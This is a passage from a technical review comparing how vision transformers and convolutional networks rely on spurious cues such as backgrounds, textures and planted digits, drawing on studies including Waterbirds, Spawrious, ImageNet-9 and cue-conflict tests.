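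Yang and colleagues classify only one of the three datasets, Waterbirds, as having a spurious correlation. The other two instead have classes or contexts that are rare or missing from the training data. The transformer's lead on NICO++ is therefore not really evidence about shortcuts. It may also be unreliable, since many of the NICO++ accuracies are round values such as 30, 40 and 50%, which suggests that the worst groups contain only a handful of test images.

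Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds result directly contradicts Ghosal and colleagues', and the difference is almost entirely in the transformer's score. ViT-B scored 89.3% in Ghosal and colleagues' study but 69.9% in Yang and colleagues', with the same pre-training dataset. The convolutional networks scored about the same, with 75.1% for Ghosal and colleagues' BiT-M-R50x1 and 74.5% for Yang and colleagues' ResNet-50.

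The 19-point gap between two fine-tunings of the same architecture is about twice the advantage that Ghosal and colleagues found for transformers. The learning rate is one possible cause. If Yang and colleagues searched the range they list for ResNets, 0.0001 to 0.01, they never tried the 0.03 that Ghosal and colleagues used for ViT. Image size, training time and the exact pre-trained weights may also have contributed. A practitioner who fine-tunes a ViT-B on data like Waterbirds therefore cannot count on the better result.

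### Dogs on the wrong background

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) considered Waterbirds and CelebA too simple, so they built a harder test, *Spawrious*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. Each breed has the same number of pictures, which removes the class imbalance that complicates Waterbirds.

The test comes in two types, each with three levels of difficulty. In the first type, each breed has its own background in 97% of the training images from one source and 87% from another. The remaining images show a background that all four breeds share. At test time, every dog appears on a background that its breed never had in training. This is usually another breed's background, but on the medium level the corgis appear on snow, which no breed had in training. In the second type, two breeds share one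 pair of backgrounds and the other two share another, and the pairs swap at test time. No test image follows the training correlation, so average accuracy is enough to show the damage. Random guessing would give 25%.

With ordinary training, ResNet50 averaged 70.2% over the six versions, ResNet18 63.1% and ViT-B 59.4%. How far ViT-B trailed varied between versions. On the medium level of the first type, it scored 68.6%, close to ResNet18's 69.9% but well below ResNet50's 76.6%. On the medium level of the second type, it scored 43.2%, while the two ResNets scored 51.4% and 53.1%.

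ViT-B did worse than the ResNets even though it started from ImageNet-21k weights. Lynch and colleagues describe the ResNets only as pre-trained on ImageNet, which usually means the smaller ImageNet-1k. For ordinary training, they tried 20 random combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation than in a study with fixed settings. They agree with researchers who see no general advantage for transformers.

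Unlike Waterbirds, Spawrious has no training pictures that show an animal on a background that points to the wrong class, although some of its backgrounds are uninformative. This may matter for the transformer. Ghosal and colleagues argue that transformers owe their advantage to learning well from such exceptions, and Spawrious gives them none to learn from. If the argument is right, it could reconcile the two studies, but it would not explain Yang and colleagues' result, because their training set did include the 56 waterbirds on land.

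## Do transformers trained on ImageNet rely less on texture and background?

The fine-tuning studies on birds, faces and dogs reached opposite conclusions, but by 2021 many researchers already regarded transformers as more robust. Their evidence came mostly from testing ImageNet-trained networks on noisy, blurred or drawn versions of ImageNet pictures, which reveals little about shortcuts. Later studies changed the texture or the background instead, and found no consistent advantage for transformers over the best convolutional networks.

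### What the 2021 studies tested

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared five vision transformers with five BiT ResNets. It used versions pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M (300 million images), all then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The test sets included ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths; ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's objects as paintings, embroidery and other renditions; and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet50 fails on them.

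The results depended on the pre-training data. With ImageNet-1k alone, the transformers did worse than ResNets of similar size on corrupted images and renditions, and larger transformers did no better than smaller ones. With ImageNet-21k, most of the transformers did better than the ResNets, and with JFT-300M their advantage grew. On ImageNet-A, they outperformed the ResNets only after pre-training on JFT-300M. However, even among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, the transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to the pixels computed to cause an error.

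Networks that were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures were generally also more accurate on the altered ones, so part of the measured robustness was just better classification. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) and *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer et al., 2021) also reported favourable results for transformers, and the belief that transformers are more robust spread.

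Corruption and shortcut learning are different problems. A corrupted photograph, like the altered chest X-rays, still contains the shortcut, such as the grass under a cow in fog. A network can also fail on a blurred cow because it needs sharp edges, which is not a spurious correlation. ImageNet-R tests reliance on texture more directly, since an embroidered cow lacks the texture of a real one, but embroidery also differs from a photograph in many other ways. Bhojanapalli and colleagues mention a more direct test from the work on BiT, in which ResNets, but no transformers, classified objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. With more pre-training data, the larger ResNets were more accurate on these pictures as well as on ImageNet.

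### Objections to the early comparisons

In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto and colleagues describe the conclusion that transformers are more robust as almost unanimous and mostly misleading. They object to the unequal pre-training, the shortened training recipe for DeiT, and the choice of convolutional networks for comparison. ConvNeXt was not yet available, and one study compared transformers only with very simple convolutional networks.

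Pinto and colleagues also question the use of the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well a network recognises that a picture belongs to none of its classes. Several studies had tested this with 2,000 unfamiliar pictures and 10,000 ordinary ones, but the area depends on the proportion of each kind and on which kind counts as positive. With the unfamiliar pictures as positives, the smallest BiT scored less than half as much as ViT-L. Pinto and colleagues prefer the AUROC, which does not depend on the proportions, and conclude that the two families do this task equally well.

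Another objection is that researchers tended to credit self-attention whenever a transformer did better, although transformers also differ from ResNets in their activation functions, normalisation and training. Pinto and colleagues therefore included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with transformer-like design and training, in their tests of background and texture.

### New backgrounds and borrowed textures

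ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto backgrounds from the same class ("mixed-same") or from a different, randomly chosen class ("mixed-random"). The background gap is accuracy on mixed-same minus accuracy on mixed-random. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of pasting and leaves the effect of a background from the wrong class.

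Cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, test how much a model relies on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) introduced them. The study used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give an aeroplane the texture of a clock, for example. It used 160 pictures for shapes and 48 for textures to make 1,280 images in 16 classes. An answer counts as correct if it names the shape.

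Pinto and colleagues ran both tests on 13 networks, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The table shows nine of them.

| Network | Parameters | Mixed-same | Mixed-random | Background gap | Cue-conflict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 25 million | 83.2% | 76.2% | 7.0 | 31.1% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 387 million | 81.2% | 76.7% | 4.5 | 32.6% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 million | 81.2% | 75.3% | 5.8 | 37.2% |
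| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 94.0% | 90.4% | 3.5 | 30.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 million | 95.2% | 92.3% | 2.9 | 37.0% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 92.4% | 88.0% | 4.3 | 30.8% |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 94.1% | 90.1% | 4.0 | 47.2% |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 90.9% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 27.0% |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 93.0% | 88.5% | 4.5 | 30.1% |

Both ViTs rely clearly less on the background than BiT-R50x1, the smallest BiT and the closest relative of ResNet50, but slightly more than ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt-B is almost exactly the size of ViT-B and has a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 4.3 for ViT-B. As a share of mixed-same accuracy, the gaps follow the same order, at 8.4% for BiT-R50x1, 4.7% for ViT-B and 3.8% for ConvNeXt-B.

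On this test, the BiT models classify about 95% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but lose 10 to 15 points when the object is moved to a background from another picture of the same class. ViT-B loses 5 points and ConvNeXt-B loses 4. Those backgrounds still match the label, so relying on misleading backgrounds can't explain most of the loss. The cause may be traces of cutting and pasting, or the resizing of the pictures, which lowered BiT's scores on other ImageNet tests. Mixed-random accuracy alone would therefore overstate how much BiT depends on the background.

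The two families differ even less on texture. With 1,280 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.3 points, so ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B and BiT-R50x1 are indistinguishable. Swin-B, which uses attention, does worst. Only ViT-L differs greatly from the rest, with 47.2%, ten points above the next best network. ViT-L was also the partial exception in the test with digits beside cars and trucks. As in that test, the number of parameters doesn't explain its lead, although the smaller ViT-B has no such lead.

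Pinto and colleagues conclude that self-attention alone may not be enough to avoid texture or background bias. Their results support that, at least for networks of about 87 million parameters. The results also fit a narrow form of the older claim, since replacing a small ResNet with ViT-L would have improved performance on both tests.

### What do cue-conflict images measure?

Many studies report cue-conflict results as a ratio called shape bias,

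shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. This ratio leaves out all other answers, and there are many of them. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when they could choose from all classes. The usual scoring considers only a preselected set of classes. This raised the figures to 20% and 30%, which still left half the images with neither answer.

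The images are part of the problem. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both cues, participants identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Style transfer offers no control over how much of each cue ends up in the picture, so an elephant's skin may completely hide a keyboard. The "texture" can also contain outlines from its source picture.

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without the network making more use of shape. A network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that had undergone strong adversarial training, which means training on images with small, deliberately harmful changes. Its shape bias was 74%, compared with 22% for an ordinary ResNet50, but it recognised shapes less well on a cleaner test.

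That cleaner test shows the two cues separately. Shape images contain only white contours on black, and texture images contain only rearranged pieces of an object's surface. The 20 classes are ones that people recognise easily from one cue or the other. For each cue, the researchers compute

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class among all the network's scores for image i. A correct first choice counts as 1, a correct second choice as 1/2 and a correct hundredth choice as 1/100. The table shows results for networks trained on ImageNet-1k.

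| Network and recipe | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, random crops | 0.55 | 0.67 | 73.4% |
| ResNet50, random crops | 0.56 | 0.57 | 76.1% |
| ResNet50, modern recipe | 0.85 | 0.68 | 79.7% |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 79.0% |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 83.1% |

The training recipe changed shape sensitivity by more than the apparent difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Outside the third row, the transformers in the table have much higher shape sensitivity than VGG16 and ResNet50, but Kim and colleagues don't compare the two families because they were trained with different recipes. The third row is the same ResNet50 after 800 passes through the data with blended images, random erasures and other augmentation, and its shape sensitivity exceeds ViT-B's. Seven other ResNet50s with modern recipes also scored higher than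 ViT-B. On cue-conflict images, however, the same change of recipe slightly lowered ResNet50's shape bias, from 22% to about 20%.

The new test also reverses the ranking of two transformers. Swin-B had lower cue-conflict accuracy than ViT-B in Pinto and colleagues' comparison, but here it is more sensitive to shape. Kim and colleagues suggest that Swin's small attention windows, which gradually take in more of the image, help it assemble an outline. The two studies used different pre-training data, so the change of test may not fully explain the reversal.

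### Were convolutional networks biased towards texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the claim that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only one place. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from all positions, so the test unfairly favours texture. The comparison with people was also skewed, because participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

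Their more basic complaint is that a forced choice measures preference rather than reliance. They therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories and measured

relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original pictures

They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail with an edge-preserving filter, and shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts.

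An ordinary ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without the overall outline, but only 28% after the finer shuffle. After that same shuffle, twenty human participants kept 76%, a ResNet50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and that better training or newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers, reduce this dependence.

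The two treatments differ in strength, which makes the contrast between 80% and 28% less decisive. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced ResNet50's performance more. The improvement from 28% to 62% doesn't have this weakness, because both networks were tested on the same shuffled pictures.

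Kim and colleagues criticise this test too. When they ran it on ResNet50s trained with methods designed to promote shape, it did not show the shift towards shape they expected. The two groups nevertheless agree about the ordinary ResNet50. In Kim and colleagues' own test, it responded about equally to shape and texture, whereas its texture bias on the cue-conflict images was about 78%.

If Burgert and colleagues are right, any advantage transformers have over ResNet50 can hardly come from escaping a texture bias, because ResNet50 did not have a strong one. Transformers may still be better at combining local parts, but a new training recipe gave ResNet50 much of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues' objection applies even if the texture bias is real, because differences in training recipe could produce the ranking of the model families. ViT-L still leads on the cue-conflict images, which all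 13 networks received in the same form, but the two criticisms make it uncertain whether that lead reflects better use of shape.

Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images relied most on colour, and that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than ordinary ImageNet models did. Ranking models by their use of shape and texture on ImageNet may therefore be a poor way to predict how much they will rely on artefacts in skin or endoscopy images.

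### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

All these tests alter the pictures, but ImageNet also contains spurious correlations of its own. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes for them. They call a feature harmful when it is enough to make a network predict a class whose object is absent. Many networks predict "hummingbird" for a red bird feeder, "freight car" for graffiti and "koala" for eucalyptus leaves. Even when a bee is visible on the feeder, the prediction can still be "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

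The search began with a ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks, because such networks have features that are easier to visualise. For each class k, the researchers wrote the network's score as a sum,

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

where each α_l(x) is the contribution of one pattern of variation among the class's training images. For hummingbirds, one of these patterns was the feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training images. Starting from a plain grey picture, they adjusted the pixels to increase one contribution at a time. If the result showed a feeder without a bird and the network was confident of a hummingbird, the feature was a candidate. A person then inspected ten patterns per class and a second person checked the findings, which left 322 harmful features in 230 classes.

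For each of 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs that show the feature without the object. They used the AUROC to measure how well a network's score for a class, such as "hummingbird", separates the hummingbird pictures in ImageNet's test set from pictures of a feeder alone. The table gives the average AUROC over the 100 classes.

| Pre-training data | ConvNeXt-L | Vision transformer |
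|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | 0.803 | 0.850 (ViT-B) |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | 0.910 | 0.917 (ViT-B) |
| ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 | 0.931 (ViT-B) |
| LAION-2B, pictures with captions | 0.879 | 0.912 (ViT-L) |

When trained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-B clearly outscores ConvNeXt-L, although it is smaller and less accurate on ImageNet (81.1% against 84.8%). After training on ImageNet-21k, the lead nearly disappears, and without the final fine-tuning ConvNeXt-L scores higher. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it rewards networks for distinguishing them from hummingbirds and koalas. No network in the comparison scored near 1.

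The choice of test pictures probably favours the transformer. A photograph was included only if the shortcut misled at least two of four convolutional networks, one of which was ConvNeXt-B, a smaller version of the network in the table. The list of features also came from a ResNet50, so it could not include a shortcut that only transformers use. The transformer's lead of 0.007 is therefore not evidence that it is more robust, and its lead of 0.047 may overstate its advantage. The results are better evidence that transformers share many of the shortcuts first found in a convolutional network.

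### Shortcuts in a few frequencies

Some of ImageNet's shortcuts are hard to see. Any image is mathematically a sum of wave patterns, called frequencies, that differ in spacing and direction. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for such sets in ResNets and transformers. The sets they found mostly correspond to textures.

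Wang and colleagues could not test every combination of frequencies, so they searched in six stages. At each stage they divided the remaining frequencies into blocks, drew many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and kept the selections that gave the network the lowest loss on the class. The blocks got smaller at each stage, and about 5% of the frequencies were left at the end. They then removed all the other frequencies from the test pictures and counted a class as affected if the network still recognised more than a share t of its pictures.

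| Network | Affected classes, t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

At the lower thresholds, ViT-B and CCT, a compact transformer with some convolutional layers, both have more affected classes than either ResNet. Strong shortcuts are rare in every network except CCT, and ViT-B has about as many of them as the ResNets.

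These counts do not prove that transformers rely more on shortcuts. The test shows that a few frequencies are enough to recognise a class, and a network that is good at recognising damaged pictures will pass it more often. Reliance is clearer when a network does worse on the complete pictures than on the filtered ones. ResNet18, for example, recognised window screens in 66% of the complete pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. ResNet50 and ViT-B behaved similarly on this class, whereas CCT generally also used other information for classes with strong shortcuts.

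Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on the kinds of altered pictures used in the 2021 studies. On ImageNet-C, the networks did better on the affected classes than on the others, because corruption leaves much of the texture in place. On ImageNet-R, whose renditions lack the original texture, they did worse on the affected classes. CCT and ResNet50 are about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures (80.6% and 80.1%), but CCT is more accurate on the corrupted ones (57.7% versus 48.9%), even though it has four times as many affected classes at t = 0.5. A transformer can therefore do well on a corruption test partly because of its shortcuts.

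## Does self-attention itself protect against shortcuts?

Transformers differ from convolutional networks in more than attention, so comparing whole networks can't show which part makes them more or less robust. Ghosal and colleagues found their vision transformers robust on Waterbirds and CelebA, and they conclude that global attention plays a crucial role in robustness to spurious correlations. Global attention can combine features from anywhere in the image, such as a bird's beak and its foot. In their fine-tuned ViT-B, the highest attention fell on the bird, and accuracy on the rare groups dropped when distant patches could no longer exchange information.

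Both observations have other explanations. Attention also helped a transformer find a planted shortcut, and some convolutional networks without attention are about as robust as transformers.

### Limiting attention to nearby patches

Ghosal and colleagues took a ViT-B that they had already fine-tuned and added a mask that let each patch attend only to patches within a distance D. The usual way to do this is to set all other attention weights to zero and rescale the rest:

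a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), summed over the patches k within distance D of patch i

Here a_ij is the weight that patch i gives to a patch j within that distance, and s_ij is the score between the query of i and the key of j. The mask did not apply to the class token, which could still attend to every patch.

As D shrank, worst-group accuracy and consistency fell steadily. At a distance of D = 2, the network failed completely on the smallest group, which in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land. The images were 384 × 384 pixels, divided into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. If D is measured in patches, each patch could receive information from at most 25 of the 576 at that distance.

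This is weak evidence that global attention protects against shortcuts, because the mask was applied only at test time. During fine-tuning, every patch exchanged information with all the others, so each block after the first learned to process vectors that already combined information from the whole image. With the mask, the second block receives vectors unlike those in training, the third receives the second's distorted output, and the errors can build up over twelve blocks. This could make a network fail whether or not it relied on a shortcut. Cutting the 3 × 3 filters of a trained ResNet50 down to a single pixel would also ruin its accuracy, but that wouldn't show that 3 × 3 filters protect against misleading backgrounds.

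The masked network's failure on waterbirds on land doesn't prove that it followed the background, either. A generally damaged network could miss waterbirds because they are the rarer class. Testing the same masked network on waterbirds over water would help to separate the two explanations.

Exempting the class token may also have favoured the background. One patch is enough to recognise water or grass, so the token could still detect either directly, but the patches showing the bird could no longer share information over long distances.

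The test shows that this network used long-range connections to classify the exceptions, but a network trained with local attention might be able to classify them without such connections. If information moved two patches per block, it could cross nearly the whole image in twelve blocks, much as it does in a stack of small filters.

Swin is close to such a network, because its attention stays within windows of 7 × 7 patches during training and testing. Its patches start at 4 pixels wide, so a window in the first stage spans only 28 pixels. Yet Swin-B came within two points of ViT-B's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The two transformers differ in other ways, but the result gives little support to the idea that robustness depends on global attention.

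### Attention on a beak, attention on a digit

To see where attention went, Ghosal and colleagues used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers:

R = A₁₂ A₁₁ … A₁

R_ij estimates how much patch i draws on patch j of the original image by the last layer. For each of the 576 patches, the one, five or ten patches with the highest values were marked. Patches from all over the image attended most to the same few parts of it, such as the beak, claws and plumage. This was true even for a waterbird on land, where a network that relied on the background should have attended to the land.

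The attention maps in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* suggest that self-attention does not itself protect against shortcuts. In the test with digits beside cars and trucks, the 30% of pixels with the highest attention in ViT-B were mostly in and around the digit, not the vehicle.

Both maps are what one would expect from a mechanism that learns to attend to whatever predicts the label. Suppose that one attention head gives the class token the output o = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j is the weight on patch j and v_j is that patch's value. For a loss L, the derivative with respect to the patch's score s_j is

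∂L/∂s_j = a_j (v_j − o) · ∂L/∂o

Training raises a patch's attention score if moving the output towards that patch's value would lower the loss, whether or not the patch belongs to the object. In Waterbirds, the background contradicts the label in 5% of the training images, so attending to the bird eventually lowers the loss. By contrast, the digit never contradicts the label, and it is easier to recognise than a vehicle.

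Attention maps also don't reliably show what a network uses. Attention rollout leaves out the dense layers in each block and the content of the value vectors. The ViT-B whose attention fell on beaks and claws still classified about 6% of the birds differently when they were placed on another background.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the opposite mismatch in chest X-rays, where one head attended strongly to text in the corner but switching it off had no particular effect on the affected images. When they repeated the test with a second ViT, fine-tuned to detect pneumonia, the predicted label changed for only one of 200 images. Covering the corner with plain grey increased the head's attention to it, which they attribute to the grey square's high contrast. A head can therefore attend strongly to a conspicuous region that has little influence on the prediction.

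### Removing one patch at a time

Influence is easier to judge by removing part of the image and checking whether the answer changes. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this one patch at a time. A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so they can leave a patch out entirely instead of painting over it, which avoids the problem with the grey square. The influence of patch k is

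Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the probability of the correct class for the whole image and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability without patch k. They then compare patches outside the box that annotators drew around the object with patches inside it:

average ratio = mean Δ outside the box / mean Δ inside the box

maximum ratio = largest Δ outside the box / largest Δ inside the box

A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings influenced the answer more than the object did.

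Kang and colleagues applied this to three ViT-B networks on ImageNet's validation images, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole picture. One network had the usual training with labels. The other two first trained without labels, one using DINO, which teaches a network to match another network's output, and the other using MAE, which teaches a network to fill in missing parts of a picture. The table separates the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly from the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

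| Training of ViT-B | Average ratio, all correct | Maximum ratio, all correct | Average ratio, some wrong | Maximum ratio, some wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

All three networks have the same attention layers, but on the images they all classified correctly, DINO's ratios are little more than half of MAE's. How much the surroundings matter to a network with self-attention therefore still depends a good deal on its training. In some images, the most influential patches covered a watermark. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned three transformers on mammograms and found that regions outside the breast sometimes influenced the diagnosis.

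The ratios are only a proxy for reliance on shortcuts. The class "space bar" has one of the three highest maximum ratios for every network, but its box contains only the bar, and the surrounding keyboard is reasonable evidence for the class. A small box also leaves more patches outside it, which can raise the maximum. The method is better suited to finding a watermark than a misleading background, because if grass fills a hundred patches, removing one may hardly change the output.

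Kang and colleagues suggest that attention makes shortcut learning worse, but they didn't test any convolutional networks, so their experiments can't confirm this.

### Removing the position embeddings

Position embeddings could also make a vision transformer susceptible to some shortcuts. Suhail and Sethi, in their 2026 follow-up with Goel, trained transformers with and without these embeddings on images in which the position of a white square indicates the class.

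The paper's abstract contradicts its results and conclusion. In the results, transformers with position embeddings relied on the square the most, and those without them came much closer to convolutional networks. The conclusion also describes transformers with position embeddings as the most reliant. But according to the abstract, transformers, "particularly those without positional encodings", ignore the actual image almost entirely.

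These claims can't both be true of the same test, because a transformer that ignored the image would do very badly once the white square was gone. The abstract may contain an error, or it may refer to the study's other shortcut, a change of brightness in one region. The paper reports accuracy only in graphs, which show results for the white square.

The version in the results section fits the theory better, because a transformer without position embeddings ignores the order of its patches. If the white square always filled one whole patch, the transformer could detect the square but not its position. In practice, it may still get some information about position, because the square could sit in a different corner of its patch for each class, or cover the object in one class and empty background in another.

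If the results are right, position embeddings are the likely reason the transformer did so badly on this shortcut. Attention alone doesn't explain it, since the transformer without position embeddings still had all its attention layers. But removing the embeddings would leave the transformer hardly able to distinguish an animal from the same patches in a shuffled order, and it wouldn't help with a shortcut that is recognisable anywhere in the image, such as grass.

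### Where in the network does a shortcut form?

Attention could also affect how early in its layers a network picks up a shortcut. To study this, Tsoy and Konstantinov built networks whose early and late layers learned from different data. They divided each of four networks into six blocks. The first block is the layer that reads the pixels, and the last is the linear layer that produces the class scores.

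They trained a clean network together with a hybrid that shared its early blocks. In each step, the hybrid received a skewed version of the same batch of images, in which the cue predicted the label. They updated the shared blocks using only the clean images, and the hybrid's later blocks using only the skewed ones. This lets the later blocks adapt gradually to the earlier ones, which wouldn't happen if layers were swapped between two trained networks. They also trained the reverse hybrid, with skewed early blocks and clean later ones.

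They then measured two quantities for the early blocks, using error rates on the clean test set:

encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early clean, late skewed)

forgetting = error(early skewed, late clean) − error(all clean)

If clean early blocks greatly reduce the error, the skewed early blocks must have made the shortcut easier to use (encoding of the spurious feature). If the error stays high even though the later blocks trained on clean data, the early blocks no longer supply enough of the core features (forgetting).

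Tsoy and Konstantinov divided both quantities by the total increase in error and calculated how much each additional block added. The table shows the share of encoding from the first three blocks and the share of forgetting from the last layer. It covers fine-tuned networks and a cue that matched the label in at least 127 of 128 images. The encoding shares are sums of the reported figures.

| Network | Encoding, first three blocks: CIFAR-10 digit | Waterbirds | CelebA | Forgetting, last layer: CIFAR-10 digit | Waterbirds | CelebA |
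|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% | 81% | 69% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% | 76% | 67% | 80% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% | 81% | 80% | 88% |

The transformer encoded the digit much earlier than the convolutional networks did. After resizing, the digit is about 70 pixels wide, or between four and five patches. A transformer can combine those patches in its first attention layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to cover the same area, which may explain the difference. The same ability supposedly lets a transformer combine the parts of a bird, but here it helped the transformer encode the shortcut.

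The block boundaries exaggerate the contrast with ConvNeXt-T, because half of its residual blocks are in the fourth block. On CelebA, all four networks encoded gender mostly in their later blocks.

DeiT-Ti encoded the digit early but lost fewer points to it than ResNet-18 or VGG-11. Some of the encoding also happens without attention. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained DeiT-Ti from scratch, its first block, which turns patches into vectors before any attention, accounted for 24% of the encoding of the bold digit and 75% of the encoding of the faint one.

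Forgetting looks much the same in all four networks and occurs mostly in the last layer. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading term, because the earlier blocks still supply most of the features needed to recognise the object. DeiT-Ti's error with the digit was 17.5% after fully skewed training and 3.4% after clean training. With only its last layer trained on clean images, the error would have been about 6%. Its last layer had learned to rely on the digit even though the core features were mostly still available. This layer is an ordinary linear classifier in both transformers and convolutional networks.

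Another experiment also found that cues spread slightly earlier in a transformer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a network on an image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer after another, they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the copy and measured

W = (z − z_replaced) / (z − z_removed)

where z is the network's score for its original answer, z_replaced is the score after the replacement and z_removed is the score for the copy. A value near 1 means that the replacement undoes the cue's effect on the score. A value near 0 means that the cue's influence no longer depends on its original location, presumably because other parts of the network now carry it.

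On Waterbirds, W became persistently low at a median of 57% of the way through ViT-B and 61% through ResNet-50. On UrbanCars, whose shortcuts are the background and an accompanying object, the medians were 62% and 66%. The ranges for the two networks overlap considerably, so a shortcut spreads at nearly the same relative depth with and without attention. This depth doesn't measure how strongly either network relies on the shortcut.

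### Robust networks without attention

ConvNeXt is the main counterexample to the claim that robustness requires attention. It has no attention layers, but it lost the fewest points to the planted digit and relied slightly less on ImageNet backgrounds than transformers of similar size. Pinto and colleagues suggest that what it does borrow from transformers may explain much of its improvement over older convolutional networks, but they say too many things differ between these networks to be sure.

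A counterexample like this can't rule out a benefit from attention. ConvNeXt's 7 × 7 filters and modern training may provide a similar benefit, and attention might still help a network that lacks them. The best evidence that attention has a separate effect is Swin's lead over ConvNeXt at equal size on Waterbirds, though the fine-tuning of ConvNeXt may explain part of that gap.

Changing only the attention would be a cleaner test. *Your Attention Matters* (Balestriero, 2025) compared five types of attention in vision transformers trained on corrupted images. The most robust was doubly stochastic attention, in which the weights each patch gives add up to one and so do the weights it receives, which limits how much attention a single conspicuous patch can attract. Its accuracy was 0.1% to 3.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the next best type. All five networks used some form of attention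 and were tested on corruption rather than shortcuts, so the result gives only a rough idea of how much the design of the attention layer might matter for shortcuts.

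## Is the advantage due to size and pre-training rather than architecture?

Much of the advantage is due to size and pre-training rather than architecture. In the preprint by Ghosal and colleagues, vision transformers beat convolutional networks on Waterbirds only after pre-training on ImageNet-21k. After pre-training on the smaller ImageNet-1k, they did far worse than convolutional networks. Larger models helped mainly when they were pre-trained on the larger dataset, and a modern convolutional network with enough pre-training did as well as the best transformer. But more pre-training data doesn't remove every shortcut, and it can introduce new ones.

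### The ranking reverses with less pre-training

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after each kind of pre-training. The transformers are DeiT models in the ImageNet-1k column and ViT models in the ImageNet-21k column. The gains are calculated from the reported figures.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 86 million | 44.6% | 89.3% | 44.7 |
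| Transformer, small | 22 million | 46.7% | 85.5% | 38.8 |
| Transformer, tiny | 6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% | 29.9 |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |
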